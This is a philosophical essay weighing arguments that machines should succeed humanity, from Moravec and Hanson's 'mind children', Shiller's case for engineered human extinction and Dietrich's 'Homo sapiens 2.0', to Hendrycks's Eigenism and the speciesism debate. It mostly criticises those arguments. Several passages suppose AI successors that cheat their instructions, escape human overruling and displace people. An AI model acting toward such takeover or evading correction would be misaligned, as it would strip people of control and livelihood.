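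People can bring up a machine for its own sake only if its life can go well or badly for it. Moravec planned to teach robots through pleasure and pain. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New Yorker, Brad Leithauser (1989) noticed that Moravec first puts both words in quotation marks, as names for messages that encourage or interrupt what a robot is doing, and then drops the marks as if the robot felt something. Minsky dismissed doubts about machine consciousness and complained that philosophers who deny it assume what they set out to prove. He may be right that nothing rules out a conscious machine, but the comparison with parents needs more than that, because people have to know that a machine is conscious before they can be glad for it.

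Moravec and Hanson rely mainly on inherited culture, which is the best ground for comparing machines to children. A system trained on a vast library has taken in more literature and science than any human child could read in a lifetime, though it may have missed what the books meant to the people who wrote them. Leithauser argues that readers can still appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* because they too are helpless before death, and that much in these works would be lost on beings who never die. But modern readers enjoy *Gilgamesh* without believing in its gods, so an heir can miss part of what a book meant and still get a good deal from the rest.

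A more serious difficulty is that a culture's heirs may be its enemies. The Romans destroyed the Greek city of Corinth in 146 BC, and for centuries afterwards they copied Greek statues, studied Greek philosophy and sent their sons to school in Athens. By Hanson's definition they were the Greeks' descendants, but that did not oblige any Greek to welcome the destruction of Corinth.

Adopted and birth children alike have particular adults who take responsibility for them and love them. An engineer could come to feel this way about a machine. Platt says Moravec chuckled like a fond father over a robot from 1979 that took five hours to travel ninety feet. Aristotle noticed the same fondness in craftsmen, and in poets, who dote on their poems as if they were children. He added that the work, if it came to life, would not love its maker as much in return.

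Even if Moravec had a parent's feelings for the robot, calling machines "our children" attributes those feelings to some eight billion people, most of whom have never encountered it and many of whom fear what it might become. One reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that people care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what its members share, but rarely about descendants as such.

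### What parents are glad about

Even if some machines are our children, it doesn't follow that we should be glad whenever they surpass us. The bus driver is glad because he loves his daughter and her work is good for her. If he just liked being surpassed, he would be equally pleased about a stranger's daughter. He would be miserable if his own daughter surpassed him as a shoplifter. Parents hope, even before a child is born, that she will do better than they did, but they still love a child who is less able than they are. They love the child first, and welcome being surpassed as part of her doing well. Moravec and Hanson reverse this order by offering what the machines will inherit and achieve as a reason to care about them.

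A parent's gladness also depends on what the child does with her success. Aurangzeb, the son of the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan, ruled a larger empire than his father had. To get the throne, he imprisoned his father in the fort at Agra in 1658, and within four years he had executed two of his brothers. Aurangzeb was Shah Jahan's child by descent, upbringing and culture, but few people would call Shah Jahan a bad father for not being glad of his son's success.

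If machines are our children, then human children are their siblings, and replacement would leave those siblings with nothing. Kulveit objects to successionism partly because most people want their own children to inherit the future. He adds that extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled and made sacrifices to get us here. Minsky also appeals to our ancestors, but in support of machine successors. He writes that we owe our minds to everything that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that it is our job to see that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". We can't know which view our ancestors would have supported, but many of them made their sacrifices to feed human children.

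Moravec's comparison with an ordinary new generation fails for a similar reason. Adults die of old age whether or not they have children, and their children rarely cause their deaths. In the future he described to Platt, the machines take over the earth and the people then alive, including the young, die as a result.

Moravec's advice that humans bow out is harsher still. In a family, it would mean that a grandmother should make way once she was no longer useful, and good children would be horrified to hear her say so. He promises people a retirement first, but that would depend on machines continuing to honour the arrangement after people had given up most of their power. When Platt suggested that robot-run companies might cheat on their taxes and find loopholes in their instructions, Moravec proposed more rules, then agreed that the system was unstable.

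### A family firm and three successors

Ines is seventy and runs the firm her grandfather founded, which builds and repairs church organs. She has to decide who will take over.

Ines's daughter Clara would be the traditional choice to take over the firm. If Clara builds better organs than her mother did, Ines will be glad about the organs and glad for Clara. If Clara instead sells the firm and becomes a contented dentist, Ines will be sorry about the firm but still glad for her daughter, so her gladness for Clara does not depend on the firm.

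Tomas was a stranger when he answered an advertisement at seventeen, and he has trained with Ines for fifteen years. If Clara hates organs, he is the better heir, and Ines can be proud to see him surpass her. This case favours Hanson, because Ines is handing on a craft, which can go to whoever has learned it. But she has also grown fond of Tomas over those years. If a competitor had bought her manuals and built better organs from them, she might be pleased about the organs but would have no special reason to be pleased for the competitor.

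The machine has learned from every drawing, ledger and letter in the firm's archive, and it can design an organ and direct the robots that build it. Its organs sound better than any the family has made, which gives Ines the same reason to be pleased about them. She can also be pleased for the machine itself, but only if it has a life that can go well. The machine has learned from the letters that her grandfather overcharged poor parishes, and it may do the same unless someone corrects it. So far it has only outperformed Ines, who still owns the firm and can overrule it.

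Suppose Ines signs the whole firm over to her successor. Retiring parents often do this for a daughter they have known all her life. Ines would want a contract protecting her pension if her successor were Tomas, but she would need much better protection if it were the machine. She has less idea what the machine will do once nobody can overrule it, and no court could fine or imprison it.

Finally, suppose the successor stops the pension, dismisses the staff and evicts Ines from her flat above the workshop to make room for more organs. Ines would not be glad, whoever the successor was, and it would probably hurt most if it were Clara. So even real kinship does not make being thrown out welcome.

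### Hanson's reply

Hanson could reply that Ines's feelings are left over from a time when DNA was the main way of passing on features. He calls DNA-encoding "a temporary choice". Evolved creatures indulge their descendants because doing so spreads their own features, and machines may spread many of our features much further than human children could.

The literal sense of "descendant" makes Hanson's claim easier to defend but less important. In that sense a pebble has descendants, and nobody has a reason to make sacrifices for them. Hanson distinguishes machines from pebbles by asking how far a descendant promotes "your influence on the universe", but many parents don't want influence on that scale. Ines, for example, wants her daughter to be happy, and doesn't long for a galaxy of beings who write invoices as she does. Another of Hanson's readers complained that he never explains why anyone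 should care about having AI descendants. People's instincts and traditions lead them to care about human children, and calling machines descendants gives them no reason to care about machines too.

Our habit of indulging our descendants also does not show that it is wise to indulge AI. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick as devotedly as her own, even after it has pushed her eggs out of the nest. Hanson can rightly reply that AI inherits a great deal from us while the cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler, but the example still shows that the urge to indulge is a poor guide to who deserves it.

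Hanson's standards also count against replacement. One requires machines to do little harm to our other descendants, and machines that ended the human line would fail it. His distinction between descendants and rivals gives little reassurance either, because he applies it to machines that do not exist yet. Once they do, they might compete with people for land and energy, as Aurangzeb competed with his father for the throne.

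Hanson is more convincing when he argues that being different from us is no reason for hostility. Humans a thousand years from now may share few of our values, but hardly anyone would want to prevent their births for that reason.

### What the comparison still supports

A machine with a life of its own might outdo people without taking anything from them. Resenting it would then be as petty as a father resenting a child who outdoes him, so the comparison with children gives people a reason to welcome being surpassed in some ways.

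The comparison also implies duties to the machines. People who create a being that can suffer owe it care and should not keep it forever for their own convenience. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) goes further in calling on people to free their artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". Parents do let their grown children go, but usually after years of learning what they are like, and the police still stop adults who attack others. Grown children gain the right to run their own lives but not their parents', so the comparison supports freedom for some machines without giving them any claim to govern people.

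Parents have responsibilities before their child exists. Minsky asks what our mind-children should know, how many we should produce and who should decide what they are like, and leaves all three questions open. A couple who could not answer such questions about a baby would have good reason to wait, and few people think a couple wrongs a possible child by not having it. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, but even his principle is meant for people who have already decided to have a child.

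## The argument that artificial beings would live better lives

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, extends Savulescu's principle from the children a couple could have to the beings humanity could leave behind. Shiller reasons that if an artificial child would have a better life than a human one, people who want the best for the next generation should choose the artificial child. He concludes that humanity should eventually arrange its own extinction so that artificial beings can have the planet's resources. Unlike Moravec's and Hanson's arguments, his doesn't require the machines to inherit anything from us, only to live well.

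His argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way they choose.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without the failings that make human lives worse.
3. People should make future generations much better off whenever the sacrifice is small by comparison, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
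4. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans can.

Shiller assumes the first premise, that artificial beings could be conscious, and does not try to prove it. He imagines artificial beings that fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. For the second premise, he points out that evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not well-being. People's joints ache and their minds dull as they age. They want to be kinds of people they cannot be, give in to temptations that do them no good, and treat each other cruelly. Someone designing artificial beings from scratch could leave out all of these problems.

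### From harming future people to benefiting them

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from a view most people already hold, that it would be wrong to keep overheating the planet for our own profit if later generations lost far more than we gained. He calls this view the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.

This argument has to deal with the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large change in energy policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. After a couple of centuries, the people alive will be different individuals from those who would have lived under another policy. If they live in heat and poverty but their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy was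 wrong, so it seems we can fail in our duties to the future without making any particular individual worse off.

Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to harm future generations should also accept a duty to benefit them. An opponent might say that polluters do something to later generations, while people who refuse to sacrifice merely allow later lives to be less good. Shiller thinks this distinction seems important only because it usually accompanies the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, and polluters don't intend the harm either. An opponent might instead say that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But in the climate case nobody's well-being falls, so a rule against lowering it can only mean that we shouldn't choose a future with less well-being over one with more. A generation that refuses to improve the future makes that choice.

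He adds that most policies with large effects on the future do some harm as well as good. A dam might flood one valley and light ten cities for two centuries, but nobody could justify building it if only the harms counted.

Another explanation of what the polluters did wrong does not lead to the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a company buries poison under a town, and forty years later a girl there falls ill. Her parents met at the company's factory, so she would not exist without it, but she can still complain that the company had no right to poison her. People on an overheated planet can similarly complain that earlier generations took more than their share. A woman born in 2150 with loving parents, a decent life and a bad back has no such complaint, even if her parents could have built a machine instead. A happy machine that nobody built has no complaint either, because it doesn't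 exist. If complaints like these explain our duties, people must leave a decent world to whoever comes next, but they need not choose the successors who would enjoy it most.

Shiller has a good reply to this. Suppose a tax of one penny today would double the well-being of everyone alive in 2150, although they would be different people from those who would live without the tax. Nobody in the untaxed future could complain, since their lives would be decent, yet refusing to pay the penny seems mean. So people probably have some reason to prefer the happier population. But both futures contain people, and most readers will think of those people as later members of their own community. It would take a further argument to show that the reason is just as strong when the happier population consists of beings of another kind.

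The comparison with Savulescu has a similar gap. He was thinking of medical choices in ordinary human reproduction, such as which of a couple's embryos to implant. Suppose the clinic offers them a stranger's embryo that would probably have a better life than any of their own. Few people think the couple have a duty to accept it, or even much reason to. Shiller can attribute this to attachment, as he does with attachment to humanity. He also relies more on his own principle than on Savulescu's, because the benefits of replacement would continue through every later generation, not just the next.

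### What the thesis permits

Shiller's conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design artificial beings that live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

His proposal is less violent than this sounds. Nobody would force the change on people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Each human generation could be much smaller than the one before, or a single generation could raise artificial children instead of human ones. He says the last people need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring. He doesn't claim that anybody is obliged to take part, and he allows that a right to reproductive freedom may let people have human children. He says only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

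With these limits, the plan probably wouldn't bring about extinction. If 99 in every 100 people were persuaded, about eighty million would still be free to have children. Extinction would require almost everyone in every generation to agree, but the people who disagreed would be the ones raising the next generation.

The Future Beneficence Principle doesn't supply the limits either. It compares the loss to us with the benefit to the future, and Shiller hopes for a perpetual utopia. Next to that, even a very large loss to eight billion people is comparatively small. If it would still be wrong to force replacement on them, people must have rights that limit what anyone may do for the sake of future well-being. Shiller can accept such rights, and his remark about reproductive freedom suggests that he takes them seriously. But then a calculation of well-being cannot settle on its own whether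 replacement should go ahead.

### Why machines might get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give several reasons in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* to think the fourth premise may be true. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The older term is "utility monster", from a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick used against utilitarianism. He argued that if one creature gained more from eating us than we lost, a utilitarian would have to feed us to it.

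A digital mind needs no farmland, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy sustaining one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life. Someone with enough hardware could copy a mind almost instantly, or run it thousands of times faster than a brain, so that it lived through thousands of years in one calendar year.

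An artificial being's experiences might also be better than ours. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal helps it nearly as much as the fire harms it. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and boredom also weakens those pleasures. An engineer could make an artificial being's best pleasures stronger than its worst pains.

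How much better an artificial being's life could be depends on what makes a life good. On one theory, well-being is getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could build a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. On this theory, a mind with no other wish would have a perfect life, and it would need almost no resources to run, but few people would give up human civilisation for a warehouse full of such minds. Shiller avoids this problem by imagining beings with friendships, art and philosophical doubts. Richer lives would presumably take more resources to support, so the efficiency advantage would be smaller than for minds with a single wish.

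### An example with numbers

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and one unit supports either one human or ten artificial beings. Each human has a welfare of 50. Each artificial being has a welfare of 90 if it is conscious and zero if it is not. These numbers are invented, but they are modest compared with those of Shulman and Bostrom.

| Use of the 100 units | Total welfare if the artificial beings are conscious | Total welfare if they are not |
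|---|---|---|
| All for humans | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All for artificial beings | 90,000 | 0 |
| 1 for humans, 99 for artificial beings | 89,150 | 50 |

Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it. A totalist who is unsure whether the artificial beings are conscious can multiply 90,000 by the probability that they are, and compare the result with the certain 5,000. The two are equal when the probability is 5,000/90,000, or about 5.6 per cent. Above that, replacement has the higher expected total. So a totalist can reject replacement because of doubts about machine consciousness only if those doubts are very strong. At a probability of 5 per cent, for example, the expected total from replacement is 4,500, and a totalist would keep the humans.

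The result is similar under other theories of welfare if the artificial beings are assumed to be conscious. Average welfare rises from 50 to 90. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes little difference, because there are ten times as many artificial beings as humans and each is better off than any human.

The conclusion is different on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Replacement doesn't benefit anyone now alive. It doesn't make the artificial beings better off either, since they would not otherwise have existed. So on this view, the 85,000 extra units of welfare are no reason to create them.

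But the same view gives little reason to protect humanity as a species. If people freely had fewer children until there were none, replacement would be no worse for the people who were never born, only for those who suffered during the decline, such as parents who had hoped for grandchildren. The view also has the consequence for climate policy that most people reject. Shiller calls the idea that we owe little to future generations an extreme position that few people hold.

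The protection offered by a person-affecting view weakens further once artificial beings exist, because more resources would then improve the lives of existing individuals. Shulman and Bostrom note that a slow digital mind could use extra hardware to run faster and so live through more years. People who hold a person-affecting view therefore have a special reason to be careful about creating such minds, because they can't ignore the minds' claims afterwards.

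### Keeping one per cent for people

The last row of the table weakens the case for complete replacement the most. If the artificial beings are conscious, keeping 1 per cent of the resources for humans reduces the total from 90,000 to 89,150, a loss of less than 1 per cent. One per cent of the present population is about eighty million people. A strict totalist would still regret the 850 lost units, but nearly all of the gain can be had without human extinction.

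Keeping some people could also insure against the possibility that the artificial beings feel nothing. If the remaining humans discovered this and had kept enough control to take the resources back, humanity could grow until the total was 5,000 again, whereas after complete replacement it would stay at zero forever. On this assumption, keeping 1 per cent for humans lowers the total by 850 if the machines are conscious and raises it by up to 5,000 if they aren't. It has the higher expected total unless the chance of consciousness is above about 85 per cent.

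*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a compromise in which digital minds would get the vast majority of resources and humans would keep some. Since digital minds would produce far more than people can, a small share might still leave people comfortable. If output rose a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would be as much as humanity has today. The wiki entry *Super-beneficiaries* adds that holding something back from the machines would "hedge against moral error", because the theory that we should give them everything might be wrong.

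Some philosophers reach a similar division by applying extra weight to groups instead of individuals. The more welfare a group already has in total, the less a further unit for that group counts. If the value of each group's welfare rises only with its square root, the best use of the 100 units gives about 5 to humans and 95 to the artificial beings. But it is hard to say which groups count, and the answer changes depending on whether people are sorted by nationality, hair color or something else.

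### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

One of three objections to replacement that Shiller considers is that imperfections make human life better. On this view, achievements are valuable because they are hard, and people who could have whatever they wanted might be happy but have no meaning in their lives. Shiller accepts much of this but replies that designers could give artificial beings imperfections too, such as making them mortal, or neurotic and unlucky in love. He argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that we don't teach our children to mismanage money so that they will value being solvent later.

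The reply answers anyone who thinks that struggle is good for people, but it raises a problem about the designers. A mother does her son no wrong when he inherits her bad temper, but an engineer who gives a being a gambling problem to make its life more meaningful has done something much stranger, and the being might reasonably resent it.

Another objection is that medicine could improve people, so there is no need to replace them. Shiller answers that improving humans is harder than designing new beings from scratch. Human traits come from complex interactions between genes and environment, and removing one fault may cause another. Even perfected humans would have large bodies that need food and space.

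This last point doesn't apply to people who copied their minds into computers, since they would need no more food or land than any other digital mind. If copying preserves the person, the efficiency of machines is a reason for people to become digital rather than die out. Torres's unaltered humans would disappear either way, but Shiller argues for creating new beings, and he doesn't show that they would do better than uploaded people.

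The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designers could produce a much greater variety of artificial beings with the same resources, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural variety. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. He adds that keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal.

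That concession changes the thesis. Humanity would not be extinct if small human communities remained, so Shiller seems willing to accept human survival as long as most resources go to the machines. He still treats the people in those communities as specimens kept to preserve the species. They would have lives of their own, and they might object to someone else deciding that a token number of humans was enough.

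### Dietrich's case from human wrongdoing

Ten years before Shiller, Eric Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) called for humanity to make way for machines because people behave so badly. Dietrich wrote that humans are "asteroids", with an effect on other species like that of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. He cited biologists who thought that up to a fifth of all species could disappear within thirty years. Recorded extinctions have so far been well below that rate, though many species probably vanish before anyone has described them.

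People also harm each other, and Dietrich thinks education can't cure this because evolution is responsible for some of the worst of it. He cites research that found having a stepfather was the best predictor of child abuse, and compares this with langur monkeys, whose males kill the infants of a defeated rival. He also attributes rape to evolution, though many scientists dispute that explanation.

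Humanity has produced art and science, so Dietrich doesn't want it to disappear without a successor. He proposes building "Homo sapiens 2.0", a race of machines that would keep what is good about people and leave out the urge to harm. He thinks humans should disappear once these machines exist.

An evolutionary explanation of an urge doesn't show that only replacing humans can control it. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen by more than 90 percent since the late Middle Ages, while human genes have hardly changed. Courts, schools and better government had to work on the same evolved tendencies that Dietrich describes. He would reply, correctly, that there is still far too much cruelty, but a trait that has responded so strongly to institutions is a poor reason to give up on the species.

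Dietrich wants the machines to let the rest of life live in peace, which also fits badly with Shiller's reasoning. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on earth as well, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial beings could make better use of the resources. Anyone who accepts replacement because it increases well-being therefore has to explain why it should stop at humans. The same logic could lead the machines to eradicate other animals, which people who accept replacement for the animals' sake would have to prevent.

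Dietrich devotes half of his article to an objection he calls Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. The objection is that machines given a complete scientific outlook, who had never thought the sun was a god or thunder anything but a shock wave, would feel no awe, and without awe they would produce no art or deep science. They would be good, but the world would have lost something that mattered.

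Dietrich answers that the machines would still have philosophy. They would be conscious and unable to explain why, and they would not know whether right and wrong depend on the results of an action or on the action itself. Plato and Aristotle are still worth arguing with after more than two thousand years, and problems that have lasted that long would make the machines wonder too.

This is a charming reply, but it undermines his plan. Dietrich wants engineers to build our best moral theories into the machines. If nobody knows whether morality depends on results, the engineers won't know whether to build a machine that would lie to save a life or kill one person to save five. They would have to guess, and no humans would be left to notice if they guessed wrong.

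### Who would design the better lives

Shiller and Dietrich both assume that good lives and good characters are fairly easy to design. Shiller doesn't argue for this, while Dietrich thinks that once scientists know which algorithms govern the human mind, they could remove at least some of the harmful parts. Neither says much about who would do the designing or who would pay for it. If people are as selfish, biased and short-sighted as both philosophers believe, they are unlikely to design minds wisely and generously.

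Shulman and Bostrom describe what might happen if market competition shaped the lives of digital minds. An owner could delete an old mind and run a more profitable one on the same hardware, so huge numbers of minds might have short lives, although each could have lived much longer. People might go on making copies until a digital worker earned only enough to pay its running costs. Nothing in this process rewards happiness, so competition might make digital minds good at earning money whether or not they enjoyed it, much as evolution made humans good at surviving.

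The scale that makes replacement attractive also makes mistakes worse. Suppose the artificial beings in the example are certainly conscious, but their welfare might turn out to be minus 90 instead of 90. The total would then be minus 90,000. Replacement has a higher expected total than the human population only if the chance that their lives go well is above about 53 per cent. Shiller assumes that this chance is high. To show that it is, somebody would have to build a few such minds and find out how their lives went, which people could do without permanently giving anything up.

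### Are lives replaceable?

Shiller knows that most readers will reject his conclusion. He says they may treat the argument as a reductio, in which an unbelievable conclusion shows that one of the assumptions must be false. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, that we could recognise them, or that we owe much to future generations. They could also hold that something about humans is hard to replace.

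Utilitarians have long argued over whether it is wrong for a farmer to painlessly kill a happy hen and hatch another just as happy. On the totalist view, total welfare is unchanged, so nothing of value is lost. People find this reasoning horrifying when it is applied to humans. That objection applies less directly to Shiller, who would not have anyone killed. But his plan would end everything that one generation passes to the next, such as languages, family names, unfinished research and recipes, unless the machines chose to continue it.

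Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, builds a theory around this kind of loss. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a community should not add up well-being from a neutral standpoint. It should multiply each being's welfare, *w*, by its connectedness, *c*, and add up the results:

S = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + …

Connectedness measures how much of the community's pattern a being carries. The pattern consists of things like the community's shared history, projects and relationships. If several beings carry the same piece of it, they divide the credit for that piece.

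Suppose that the 100 humans in the example together carry their community's whole pattern. Their connectedness adds up to 1, and at a welfare of 50 they contribute 50. Suppose also that the 1,000 artificial beings know nothing about the community except its language and books, which make up a fifth of the pattern. Because they all know the same things, their connectedness adds up to only 0.2, and at a welfare of 90 they contribute 18. A million of them would still contribute 18. Replacement therefore makes things worse, and Hendrycks uses the same reasoning to argue against a world of a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living.

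If the successors resemble us enough to carry more than five ninths of the pattern, they contribute more than 50, and replacement again comes out better. Ines's machine, which has learned every letter and drawing in the archive, might already carry more of the firm's pattern than Clara does. So Hendrycks gives a reason against replacing people with strangers, but not with machines that have taken in enough of human life.

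Dividing the credit also has an ugly implication. A newborn baby carries almost none of a community's history, and a refugee who arrived yesterday carries very little, so by this measure the community should hardly care how well their lives go. Hendrycks says the penalty for redundancy isn't essential to the theory. But without it, each of the 1,000 artificial beings gets full credit for a fifth of the pattern, and together they contribute 18,000. The humans would contribute at most 5,000, even if each carried the whole pattern.

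In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue more simply that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. The artificial beings that Shiller imagines would have these qualities too, so the qualities don't favour humans over them. It matters more that the value is absolute. If the value of persons is not a quantity, nobody can justify removing some of them by pointing to a larger number of happier ones, and comparing 5,000 with 90,000 is a mistake. This rules out killing people to make room for machines. It less clearly requires anyone to have children, since a person who is never born has no value for others to respect. Lavazza and Vilaça apply the argument to humanity as a whole and think we should preserve humanity. They would also build artificial successors, but as insurance in case humanity dies out anyway.

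## Loyalty to humanity and the charge of speciesism

Lavazza and Vilaça defend humanity by pointing to qualities that a machine might one day share. Elon Musk defended it more bluntly in an argument with Larry Page about the danger of intelligent machines. Page called him a "specieist", and Musk replied, "I f----ing like humanity, dude". IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, citing the New York Times, places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

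Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as saying he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" By his account, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a speciesist "because I care about humans more than AI". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the court OpenAI existed because of that insult. The story suited his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that the jury rejected the suit in May.

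The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue, explained the insult differently in *Life 3.0* (2017). As he understood it, a specieist treats a form of life as inferior just because it is made of silicon instead of carbon.

Musk and Tegmark describe different faults. A father can care more about his own daughter than about the girl next door without thinking that the neighbor's girl is inferior. It would be much worse if he thought her pain didn't count.

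### Singer's test

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it. He thinks ignoring a pig's pain because of its species is like ignoring a man's pain because of the colour of his skin.

He does not think that killing a pig is as serious as killing a typical adult human. Most humans are aware of themselves and can want things for their own future, and he calls any being with these abilities a person, whatever its species. He applies this test to each individual, so a human embryo is not a person, but a machine that was aware of itself and had hopes for its future would be.

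### Williams and the missing point of view

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this way of thinking in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He agreed with Singer that humans have no special importance to the universe. Renaissance writers had thought that they did, and so had Martin Luther, who considered people wretched but never doubted that God was watching them. Bertrand Russell, by contrast, dwelt on the smallness of the earth and the shortness of human life. Williams thought Russell was muddled, because there is no test of cosmic importance for people to fail.

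Things can be important only from somebody's point of view. People who put humans first may therefore mean only that humans matter more to them, without claiming that humans matter more than anything else in the universe. Sigal Samuel's remark in Vox that "we're valuable to us" rests on the same idea.

This makes it harder for Page to claim that digital minds are simply better, but it does not yet show that loyalty to humans is justified. A critic of speciesism such as Singer, who cares about pigs, doesn't need a cosmic point of view either. The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that a person who judges humans to be no more important than other animals is also judging from a human point of view.

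Williams also argues that people already treat being human as important. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send every fire engine they can, without asking how self-aware the victims are. He doubts that the qualities Singer prefers, such as self-awareness, have any better foundation. If self-awareness matters because people value it, then being human matters for the same reason. If it matters because the world is simply better for containing it, the claim depends on the cosmic point of view that he rejects.

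Singer doesn't base his case on either claim, because he thinks what ultimately matters is how well or badly lives go for those who live them. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams replies that feeling all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Singer and Julian Savulescu both complained that this was a straw man, because Williams considers only a utilitarianism that counts suffering but not happiness.

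They are right about that. An observer who also felt every pleasure might well want the world to continue. But that observer might still replace humanity with Shiller's happier artificial beings, so Williams's worry about where impartiality leads remains.

### Which side are you on?

Williams ends by imagining visitors from space. Hostile ones present no moral difficulty, since people would just defend themselves. He then supposes the visitors are kind, fair, and much more experienced than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their customs. Humans would survive but would no longer be in control.

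Williams then supposes that these wise visitors conclude that human prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes the humans. Some people would collaborate and others would resist. The collaborators accept only principles that any reasonable being could share, and the visitors are more reasonable than they are. A collaborator who hesitates to accept her own removal cannot be sure that her hesitation isn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left to ask her is "Which side are you on?"

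Singer answered that people ask this question in wartime to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. He thought the proper reply is that we should side with whoever is doing right. He considered it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find removing humanity necessary. But if removing humanity were the only way to prevent far greater injustice and misery, he thought people should put aside the instinct to defend their own kind.

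Singer's reply succeeds against blind loyalty. If the visitors had come to free slaves whom humans were keeping, "Which side are you on?" would be a shameful question. But Singer assumes that people can work out what is right before they consider loyalty, and loyalty is sometimes part of what is right. A woman who sits with her dying father, when she could be comforting two strangers down the corridor, has not put her own side before morality. Williams's resister can say the same about his loyalty to humanity, but he still has to show that belonging to a species is enough like belonging to a family, and not too much like belonging to a race.

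### The comparison with racism

Williams thinks that few racists have considered a person's race a sufficient reason for discrimination in itself. When someone demanded a justification, they made false claims about intelligence or character that conveniently supported their position. People who favour humans, by contrast, usually offer no reason beyond "It's a human being".

Savulescu argues in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" that humans would have duties to radically enhanced and posthuman beings. He thinks the difference Williams sees between racism and loyalty to humanity is only an accident of history. Racists could drop the false biology and say that they just prefer their own race, and defenders of humanity could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that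 a fact about people can be fundamental even if it might have been otherwise.

Grau interprets Williams fairly, but Savulescu has the stronger argument. A landlord who says "I just prefer white tenants" is racist even though he has made no false claim about anyone's intelligence. If giving no further reason for his preference does not excuse him, it cannot excuse anyone who favours humans.

Williams also points out that animals cannot ask for a justification. The only question people face about pigs is how to treat them. A man who thinks this is the only question about women is already prejudiced, because women have their own views about how men and women should live together. This distinguishes speciesism from sexism, but the difference would disappear for a machine that could understand and dispute how people treated it. Williams accepts this in the case of the aliens, writing that anyone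 who thought the only question was how humans should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

So whether favouring humans over such a machine resembles racism depends on what people refuse it. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, but Scott Alexander bets that even Page would want the humans to win. He asks whether a Native American was racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He plainly was not, because the colonists had no right to what he refused them, whereas the landlord refuses people something they have as much right to as anybody else.

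Alexander explains this by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property, which conscious machines might also have. An invasion is wrong because it violates these rights, but Shiller's gentle replacement doesn't violate them, since it involves no force. Anyone who wants to oppose such a replacement needs a reason for humanity to continue, and loyalty might be one.

### How strong the loyalty has to be

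In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) test Williams's example of the burning building by changing who is inside. If the victims are permanently unconscious humans, people feel much less urgency. If the choice is between one of these humans and a friendly alien who can think and plan, the rescuer should save the alien. The case for rescue seems to depend on the victims' minds rather than their species.

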